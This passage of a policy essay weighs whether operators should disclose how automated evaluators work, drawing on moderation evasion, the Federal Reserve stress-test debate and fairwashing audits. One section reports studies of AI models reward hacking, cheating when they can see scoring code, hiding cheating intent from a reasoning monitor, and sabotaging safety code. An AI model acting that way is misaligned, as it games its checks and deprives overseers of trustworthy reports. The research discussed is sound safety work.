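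Secrecy doesn't prevent evasion, though. Instagram once restricted tags that promoted eating disorders without publishing a list of them. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues found in *#thyghgapp* (2016) that users moved to variants, which became more elaborate over time. Users didn't need the list to do this because they could see which tags had stopped working.

Having to guess at the rules can also distort acceptable speech. Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023). The creators used coded language to avoid moderation they considered unjustified, and they often had to guess what would trigger it. They resemble the accounts that climbed to 63 in the model. A creator who guesses wrong makes her video harder to understand and gains nothing.

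Neither study shows that publishing the rules would have reduced evasion. People who promote eating disorders would probably have used a public list to choose variants faster. But the studies do show that when the rules are secret, people can usually still game the evaluator, though more slowly and with more mistakes, and with some harm to people who had no reason to game it.

### The Federal Reserve's stress test

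The Federal Reserve's dispute over its stress test is the closest precedent for publishing how an evaluator works, because the people it judges have the skill, money and motive to exploit it. Each year, the Fed uses models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. Since 2020 the result has helped set each bank's "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + planned dividends

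The capital ratio is the bank's common equity divided by its risk-weighted assets, and the dividends are four quarters' worth divided by the same assets. If a bank's ratio starts at 12% and is projected to fall to 9%, and the bank plans dividends of 0.5%, the formula gives 3.5%. If the bank could raise its projected low point to 10% without reducing its real risk, it could hold one percentage point less capital.

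For years the Fed published the hypothetical recession used in its bank stress tests and the results, but not the full models. It explained in a Federal Register notice (2019) that banks could use the details to change their results without changing their risks, which would give a misleading picture of their weaknesses. It also warned that banks might all buy the assets that did well in the models, and then all lose money if those assets fell. They might also copy the Fed's models instead of building their own, creating a "model monoculture" in which every bank missed the same dangers.

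The notice adopted a compromise in which the Fed would publish some important equations, the key variables, and loss rates for groups of similar loans. It would also publish hypothetical loan portfolios with the losses its models projected for them. Readers could then see how the evaluator treated realistic cases without having its complete formula, and no bank's own loans would become public.

The Fed also recalled that before the first test in 2009, many analysts and institutions had warned that publishing losses for individual banks would destabilise the system. By the Fed's account, publication instead increased confidence in the process.

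### The test that failed in public

One commenter on the Fed's plan cited an American stress test that full disclosure had supposedly made ineffective. The test applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which together held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages by 2008. The law required their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to make the test specific enough for anyone with the data to run it. Both companies passed comfortably from 2002 until June 2008. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

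Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the part of OFHEO's stress test that dealt with 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. OFHEO had estimated its model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times what the model predicted. The stress scenario was also too mild. Its house prices rose for the first ten quarters and fell by 11% from peak to trough, while actual prices fell by 18%.

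The economists then reran the test with regular updates and more variables, such as credit scores. This version would have identified the capital shortage about a year earlier. With the actual fall in house prices as the scenario, it would have done so almost two years before the government took over.

So the main failure was that the model wasn't updated, and gaming was at most a secondary one. Disclosure may have contributed to the lack of updates, because OFHEO had published every equation and parameter in an official rule, and any material change would have been an administrative burden. But Frame and colleagues also blame the companies' political power over a weak, underfunded supervisor. They write that the arrangement "would have allowed" the companies to take risks the model captured badly, but this doesn't show that the companies chose loans to exploit it.

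An operator that has to announce and defend every change to its evaluator may stop improving it, a risk that has little to do with evasion. AI evaluators need frequent changes, so a slow approval process could do more damage than the disclosure itself. If the operator instead published a new description after each change, it would avoid most of this problem because it wouldn't need permission first.

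### The Fed changes its mind

In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish almost everything about its models. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a Fed staff memo, lists what would be published: each model's equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, the reasons behind it, and the alternatives. The Fed would also invite comments before any material change, defined as one that moves a single bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points or the average bank's by at least 0.1.

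The staff expected better models, more confidence in the test's fairness and easier planning for banks. They acknowledged that the process could encourage a model monoculture, or delay changes while risks built up in areas the test treated leniently. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, another governor, Waller (2025), supported the plan partly because he expected outside feedback to improve the models.

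Barr's objections went further than the Fed's old ones. He expected banks to buy riskier assets where the models underestimated losses, and to adjust their balance sheets temporarily to look safer for the test. He also predicted that banks would complain about every feature that raised their requirements and stay silent about features that were too generous. If he is right, comments will make the evaluator more lenient over time even if every comment is accurate. A platform that invited comments only from the people its evaluator had penalised would face the same bias.

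According to Barr, the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much. He also said that changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. But that increase would have come from the new models, not from publishing them, and the Fed expected other changes to offset most of it.

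The Fed's reasons for reversing its position did not include a finding that gaming was harmless. Industry groups had sued it in December 2024, and its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said that the Board had promised more transparency "in an effort to avoid litigation" (Federal Reserve, 2025). She also argued on principle that capital rules should be open to public scrutiny.

Events in 2026 have not settled the matter. In February, Barr (2026) said in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the comment process was already causing stagnation, because the Fed was leaving buffers at outdated levels while it revised the test. In June, banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform, according to Campbell (2026) in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. The small decline may not reflect gaming, since Barr had described the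 proposed 2026 scenario as unusually mild. Banks also had less reason than usual to improve their results artificially, because the results would not change anyone's buffer.

The Fed adopted the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. 鲍's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, explains that averaging will start in 2028 so that it uses only models that have been through public comment. Banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and the one that causes larger losses will count. That should make preparing for a single shock less useful.

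It will therefore take several years to learn whether banks exploit the published models. Even then, researchers will have to separate the effects of gaming from those of changes in the scenario, the models and the banks' real business.

### AI models that know their evaluators

Gaming works somewhat differently when the evaluator scores another AI model in training. The model may learn to exploit a flaw in the evaluator, which researchers call reward hacking. A published policy could matter because developers train models on large amounts of internet text, which may include descriptions of the evaluators.

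Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They invented 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and generated documents that described them as known flaws of reward models. They trained a model on these documents and then trained it to exploit most of the biases. The model also exploited biases left out of that second stage, which it had encountered only in the documents.

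This shows that a model can turn a written description of an evaluator into behaviour that suits the evaluator. But the researchers had deliberately trained this model to exploit the other biases, so the result doesn't show that reading a description is enough to make a model try to exploit an evaluator.

Hu, Wright and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reading in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), also from Anthropic. Their documents discussed whether Claude tends to exploit its rewards but contained no demonstrations. Training on documents that claimed Claude has this tendency made models more sycophantic and occasionally led them to tamper with the tests in coding tasks, while documents that denied it either had no effect or improved behaviour. Further training of the kind developers use before release removed the worst behaviour,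 though some subtler effects remained.

A model may also be more likely to game an evaluation if it can see the scoring method while it works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks and under 1% of runs on another. It could see the scoring code in the first set but usually couldn't in the second. METR thought this probably explained part of the difference. The two sets contained different tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from seeing the code.

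Withholding an evaluator's policy does little to prevent gaming when the evaluator's verdicts are used to train the model. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's written reasoning and detect plans to cheat on coding tasks. When they began to penalise such reasoning in training, the model learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat. It did not have the monitor's instructions, but it had received many verdicts, which can teach a model what its evaluator rewards, much as they let a researcher infer the evaluator's policy.

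A model that learns to exploit its evaluator can also misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat in coding tasks, then trained it on tasks they knew were vulnerable. It learned to cheat, and in a later test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. The harm came from combining a documented flaw with a training task that still contained it. A developer that fixed the task before publishing the description would remove much of the danger for its own models.

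Current judges still have this weakness. Nagl's 2026 review finds that LLM judges reward answers that exploit whatever an optimiser has learned about their disposition, and that no judge with a rubric is yet robust to manipulation. He compares eight grading methods, three of which use an LLM judge to score a single answer. All three failed on robustness, including the one with a detailed rubric for each task.

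A developer can keep a document out of its own training data and ask other developers to do the same. But news articles and discussions would repeat the contents, and a filter for the original would miss many of them. It is safest to assume that later models will have been trained on anything a developer publishes about its reward models.

Language models can also make gaming easier for people. If software halved the cost of each added point in the trust score example, accounts scoring 44 or more would raise their scores to meet a public cutoff of 60. To stop them, the platform would have to raise the cutoff to 76, and the total cost to deserving accounts would be 68 instead of 36. A ten-year-old assessment of the risk may therefore be too optimistic.

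### Which rules, readers and adversaries

The risk of publication depends on what a reader could do with each part of the policy. The table gives the likely effects.

| Content | Ordinary user | Determined evader | AI model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about the harm itself | Can comply or object | Learns little | Can learn the intended behaviour |
| Acceptable content that the evaluator wrongly flags | Can avoid or contest wrongful verdicts | May learn which proxies to avoid | May avoid harmless content |
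| Harmful content that the evaluator misses | Gains little | Learns where the gaps are | May learn to exploit them |
| Exact thresholds | Gains little unless her own score is visible | Can aim just below them | Usually learns them from the scores anyway |
| False-positive rates by language or group | Can compare services and challenge unfairness | Learns little | Learns little |

Disclosures about wrongful flags and missed harms need different treatment. Publishing that an evaluator often flags factual statements about minorities mainly helps people who were doing nothing wrong, while an equally accurate description of the threats it overlooks mainly helps people who make threats. The same applies to error rates by language. Ukrainian speakers can learn from a high false-positive rate in Ukrainian that their posts may be wrongly flagged, but attackers can use a high rate of missed violations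 to choose which language to write in.

The second row of the table is the difficult case, because the same proxy can harm innocent users and catch guilty ones. If an evaluator relies on the word "shaheed" to find praise for terrorists, a mourner and a recruiter could both use that information. How much this matters depends on how many mourners and recruiters there are, whether the recruiters would have found out anyway, and how soon the operator can replace the proxy with something better. If the word catches mostly mourners, the rule is a bad one, and keeping it secret helps it stay in place.

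Adversaries differ in how much they need a published policy. Most people whose posts are removed are not trying to defeat the system, and someone who posts a single angry comment is unlikely to study the policy first. Commercial spammers are likely to read it, but they can also submit thousands of trial posts, so publication mostly saves them time. Someone seeking help with a weapon can't safely make many attempts, so a description of the gaps would help them much more.

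An operator can disclose a policy to a limited group instead of the whole public. A vetted tester who learns what a weapons classifier misses can help repair it, and the delay before wider release can depend on that repair. For ordinary moderation, an operator that expects widespread gaming could test for it by showing the extracted rules in a random selection of communities, as Matias did with written rules. Reviewers who don't know which communities saw the rules could then look for violations that the evaluator missed.

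## What should a disclosure contain, and who should see it?

An operator can disclose different parts of an evaluator's policy to different readers. The public needs enough information to understand the rules and how well the evaluator follows them. Anyone checking the operator's disclosures also needs the prompts, thresholds and verdicts.

### Five kinds of reader

| Reader | What they could do with the policy | What they could leak |
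|---|---|---|
| The public | Follow the rules, object to them, compare services | Nothing more, since evaders can read whatever the public reads |
| The person affected | Contest a verdict or rewrite a post | The reason for one verdict |
| Vetted researchers | Extract rules, test neglected languages, publish patterns | Users' posts, and gaps the operator hasn't repaired |
| Auditors | Compare the disclosure with actual verdicts | Prompts, thresholds, trade secrets |
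| Regulators | Demand missing material, order repairs, impose fines | The same as auditors |

One person's explanation reveals little, but if thousands of people learned which word had changed the verdict on their posts, they could pool the answers and reconstruct much of the evaluator's policy. In ordinary moderation an operator should accept this risk, because people can't properly contest a verdict without knowing the reason for it. But the operator of a classifier that blocks help with weapons could reasonably tell users only the category of the blocked request.

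Regulators can demand the most material and are also best placed to misuse it. An official who knew exactly how an evaluator treats posts about a politician could press the company to remove more of them. Auditors have no such power, but under EU law the company pays them, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Researchers can publish what they find but can't order the company to fix it. A large platform should therefore have to disclose to at least one reader who can compel answers and one who is free to publish.

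### What to include

| Content | Public version | Confidential version |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Published rules and most internal guidelines | Guidelines that would expose an investigation |
| Operative instructions | The model, what it sees, and the prompt unless there is a specific risk | Full prompt, thresholds and routing rules |
| Extracted rules | The rules, with separate fidelity for removed and kept items | Rival rule lists that fit about equally well |
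| Known departures | Wrongful flags, and missed harms after repair | All missed harms |
| Error rates by group | False positives by language, dialect and target | Missed violations by the same groups |
| Version and change log | Date of each change and share of verdicts it altered | Test items and full results |
| List of what is withheld | Type of material, reason and review date | The material itself |

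The operator should say what content the evaluator receives, because the evaluator can't apply a rule to content it never gets. In a comment to the Oversight Board, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, asked how well language models can enforce rules in usernames and audio as well as comments, and whether they will treat accounts with large followings the same as other accounts. If popular accounts go to a separate queue, the operator should at least disclose that.

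The disclosure should also say who applied the extracted rules in the fidelity test, since two language models can apply the same rules differently. Each withheld item needs a review date, because temporary secrecy can easily become permanent without one.

### The Judge Card

The closest thing to a standard form is the Judge Card, which Weng and colleagues designed for LLM judges that assess the safety of AI agents. It identifies the judge, the policy and the test items, and reports the Policy Invariance Score, which reflects how well the judge's verdicts follow a policy's meaning instead of its wording.

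The card also turns the score into a label, from "Robust" (at least 0.8) down to "Unreliable" (below 0.4). No judge in the study was rated Robust. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it unsafe for an agent to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms, but rated it safe when the policy's wording changed from "must not" to "is prohibited from".

A card is valid only for one policy at one time. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.28 in the original test, 0.48 when the researchers repeated it later, and 0.66 under a different policy. They think the provider may have changed the model between the first two tests. So an operator can't reuse a card from someone else's test of the same model.

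The main tests take eight calls to the judge per item, three with the original policy and five with rewrites. With 200 to 500 items, that is 1,600 to 4,000 calls, plus some for the strict and lenient policies. The researchers' published tool can check the rewrites automatically, so an operator doesn't need human annotators.

The card measures stability, so a judge that misreads a policy the same way every time could get a high score. It also has no place for extracted rules or error rates by group. It would work well as one page of a longer disclosure, but it can't replace one.

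### Rules that software can find

People also have to be able to find a disclosure. Bellack (2026), in *Practical transparency #2*, proposes that each platform list the name and address of every rules document in a plain text file called rules.txt. The idea comes from robots.txt, the file that sites use to tell search engines which parts of the site to leave out. With this list, an AI assistant could find the relevant rules and explain them to a user.

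The present arrangement is messy. Bellack reports that one project tracking 671 companies found 134 types of rules document, 99 of which appeared only once. He hopes a single file for all kinds of rules would attract more supporters than similar proposals in 2013, 2023 and 2024, which failed to catch on. He suspects that each was too specific. They may also have failed because companies gain little when outsiders can compare their rules more easily.

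An operator could list its evaluator disclosure and change log in the same file, and archives could then record every new version automatically. That would make the operator's statements easier to find and compare, but somebody would still have to check them against the evaluator's verdicts.

### A specimen disclosure

Suppose Fernhill, an invented discussion site, uses a language model to judge comments that users have reported or an earlier filter has flagged as possible hate speech. It judges 100,000 comments a month and removes 20,000. Fernhill's public disclosure might look like this:

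| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Version 4.2, in use since 2 November 2026. It reads the comment and the one it replies to. It does not read usernames, images or audio. |
| Written policy | Do not attack people for their race, religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation or gender identity. You may quote hate speech to criticise it, and you may reclaim slurs. |
| Operative instructions | The model receives the policy and 12 examples. We publish the prompt and nine of the examples. |
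| Extracted rules, in order | 1. Keep a comment that quotes hate speech to criticise it, unless the author adds an attack. 2. Keep a reclaimed slur if the author mentions belonging to the group. 3. Remove any other comment that contains a slur. 4. Remove comparisons of a protected group to animals, dirt or disease. 5. Remove calls to expel a protected group or take away its rights. 6. Keep everything else. |
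| Fidelity | The rules match 90% of verdicts: 82% of removals and 92% of comments left up. Of the removals they predict, 72% happen. Two staff members applied the rules without seeing the verdicts. |
| Known departures | Our policy allows reclaimed slurs even if the author does not mention belonging to the group. The evaluator usually removes them. It also misses the juice-box emoji as a code for Jews. We aim to fix both by 31 January 2027. |
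| Error rates | The evaluator removes 2.5% of acceptable comments, and 9% of those in Jamaican Patois. It misses 10% of violations. |
| Last change | The new model changed 3% of verdicts on our fixed test set. |
| Withheld | The removal threshold, three examples and some coded terms that the evaluator misses, because evaders could use them. Our auditor has them all. We will review this on 1 March 2027. |

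The extracted rules list exceptions before violations, as Badhe and Tiwari do in their playbooks. Rules 2 and 3 conflict with the written policy. A gay user whose comment disappeared could cite the policy in an appeal, or mention that he is gay the next time he posts. A bigot could also pretend to be gay, so publishing rule 2 has a drawback. But Fernhill intends to stop relying on users' statements that they are gay, and until then the users its policy protects have the most to gain from knowing about the rule.

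The emoji is a code for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". CyberWell describes an AI-generated Instagram video that used it to celebrate the Holocaust. Fernhill reveals little by naming this code because it is already public, but a code that only a small group knows is better left out of the disclosure until the evaluator can catch it.

### How an auditor would check it

An auditor could start with the claim of 90% fidelity. She draws comments at random from Fernhill's log, has people apply the published rules without seeing the verdicts, and counts the matches. The number of comments she needs is

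n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected fidelity, d is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate 90% fidelity to within 2 percentage points, she needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.02², or about 865 comments. The number hardly depends on the size of the platform, so an auditor at Meta would need about the same sample.

The other claims need more work. The table shows how many comments of each kind she needs for the same 2-point margin, and how many a random sample of 865 would contain.

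| Claim | Comments needed | Expected in a random 865 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules match 90% of all verdicts | 865 | 865 |
| Rules match 82% of removals | 1,418 removed comments | 173 |
| Rules match 92% of comments left up | 707 kept comments | 692 |
| Evaluator removes 9% of acceptable comments in Patois | 787 acceptable comments in Patois | About 35 |

The last row assumes that 4,000 of the 80,000 acceptable comments are in Patois. A random sample would include only about three wrongly removed Patois comments, far too few to check the 9% figure. The auditor should therefore sample removed and kept comments separately and weight the results by each group's real share: 0.2 × 82% + 0.8 × 92% = 90%. To check the Patois figure, she has to find enough Patois comments and have Patois speakers judge which are acceptable.

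### Disclosures written to look good

The evaluator removes acceptable comments in Patois about four times as often as other acceptable comments, but none of Fernhill's six rules covers Patois. These extra removals come to only about 270 of 100,000 comments a month, so a rule that predicted all of them would raise fidelity by less than 0.3 percentage points. A company could therefore leave out such a rule without noticeably changing its headline fidelity figure.

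Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, showed how far this can go. Fairwashing means explaining an unfair system with a simpler model that looks fairer. They trained systems to predict people's income, response to a bank's marketing, reoffending and credit default. Then they looked for simple models that copied the systems' verdicts as closely as possible while keeping differences between groups below a set limit:

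minimise disagreement(e, b), subject to unfairness(e) ≤ ε

Here b is the original system, e is the simple model that supposedly explains it, and ε is the limit. Simple models with less than half the original system's unfairness still had fidelity above 92% for income, 96% for marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit default.

Some of these results are less alarming than they look, because the credit systems treated men and women almost alike to begin with and halving the gap changed few verdicts. The systems that predict reoffending are a harder test. Their predictions for Black and white defendants differed by 24 to 28 percentage points, and the guarantee on fidelity fell to 81%. All four datasets were also tables of personal details, which are simpler than social media posts.

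Still, the misleading explanations worked about as well for people they hadn't been built for, and even for other systems. An auditor therefore can't count on a drop in fidelity on new items or after an update to reveal one. She should calculate each group's error rates from the evaluator's own verdicts, never from the extracted rules. She should also ask for the rival rule lists and check how much their treatment of groups differs.

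A company can falsify the evidence too. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes an arms race between companies that fake compliance and auditors who try to detect it. For example, a company could give auditors a hand-picked set of decisions, or send the auditors' test items to a more lenient version of the evaluator. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes checking the company's answers against a second source that the auditor trusts, even if the two don't match perfectly.

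On a platform, the second source could be removal notices that users donate. If Fernhill had deleted 5% of its removals from the log at random, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 donated notices was for a removal missing from the log. The auditor should also draw her own sample from verdicts that users have already received.

### Limiting what evaders learn

Delaying publication can reduce gaming. An operator that finds a type of threat its evaluator misses could tell vetted testers immediately and the public after the repair. The delay needs a deadline, because otherwise the operator could keep the gap secret by never repairing it. If the gap can't be repaired, the auditor can decide whether to extend the delay. Information about wrongful flags is much less useful to evaders, so it doesn't need a delay.

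An operator can also publish principles and examples but withhold the thresholds. Fernhill could publish 50 invented comments with their verdicts, much as the US Federal Reserve did with hypothetical loan portfolios. Many users would find these easier to follow than a list of rules. Fifty varied examples would not help evaders much, though thousands close to the cutoff would let them estimate it. The auditor should choose some of the examples, since Fernhill might otherwise pick only those that make the evaluator look sensible.

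Confidential access, such as the Oversight Board's early look at Meta's system, keeps the sensitive material from the public. The Board had already been using individual cases to investigate the design of Meta's automated systems (Oversight Board, 2024). Early access is better in one respect, because the Board can ask about a weakness before that weakness leads to thousands of appeals.

But it doesn't give the public the test results that the Board's co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, asked Meta to publish. They wanted the results to include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and to show how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones". If the Board's report doesn't mention Arabic, for example, readers won't know whether the Board found no problem, didn't look or wasn't allowed to say. Meta and the Board could prevent this by publishing the terms of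 access, including what the Board may report without Meta's consent.

These designs can be combined. For most moderation, the best arrangement is probably to publish rules and wrongful flags immediately, publish missed harms after the evaluator is fixed or a deadline passes, and show thresholds only to auditors, regulators and vetted researchers.

### Small operators and frequent updates

At 30 seconds per comment, one person needs about seven hours to apply extracted rules to 865 comments. Checking 787 acceptable comments for each of ten groups would take another 66 hours, not counting the time to find them. Meta could easily staff this work, but the volunteers who run a hobby forum could not.

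A small forum could publish its prompt, the model's name and version, and the date of each change. It could also check fidelity on 100 comments, which takes under an hour and gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points if the measured fidelity is near 90%. A company that supplies the same evaluator to many forums could run the larger tests for all of them, but the results would be only a rough guide for a forum that had written its own prompt.

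Frequent updates are a problem for operators of any size, but they don't always require a new extraction. Fernhill can rerun its fixed test set after each update. If 3% of the verdicts change, the fidelity of the old rules on that set can fall by at most 3 points, even if the rules had predicted all of those verdicts correctly. Fernhill could therefore note small updates in the change log and extract the rules again when, say, 5% of verdicts have changed.

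The operator would have to check the error rates for each group more often. A change in 3% of verdicts affects about 3,000 comments a month. If most of those were in Patois, the evaluator could become far harsher on Patois speakers while the overall figures barely changed. Operators that rent a model should also run the tests on a schedule, because the provider may update the model without telling them.

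### Penalties for a false disclosure

American consumer law already covers some false claims about AI evaluators. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged in 2025 that independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. According to the complaint, the underlying model had been trained or tuned only for academic writing. A fidelity figure could mislead in the same way if the operator didn't say which items it had tested.

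The final FTC order bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The order is a good model for evaluator disclosures because it requires evidence whether or not anyone can prove the company knew a claim was false. New York's Hateful Conduct Law, by contrast, punishes only knowing violations.

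California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes an exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". Lawmakers added the exception by amendment and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. For evaluators, the reasonableness requirement would matter most, because an operator that published a fidelity figure without running a test might sincerely believe it but could hardly call it reasonable.

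A disclosure can be true even if its rules predict some verdicts wrongly. By Fernhill's own account, its list mispredicts the verdicts on 10,000 comments a month. But if an auditor tested 865 random comments and found 80% fidelity, chance could not plausibly explain the gap from the disclosed figure. Unless an update explained it, Fernhill should have to correct the figure, notify its users and pay for another audit. Regulators should reserve large fines for operators that invent results or hide evidence. They should also be more lenient about departures that operators report themselves than about those an auditor discovers, because otherwise operators would have a good reason not to look for them.
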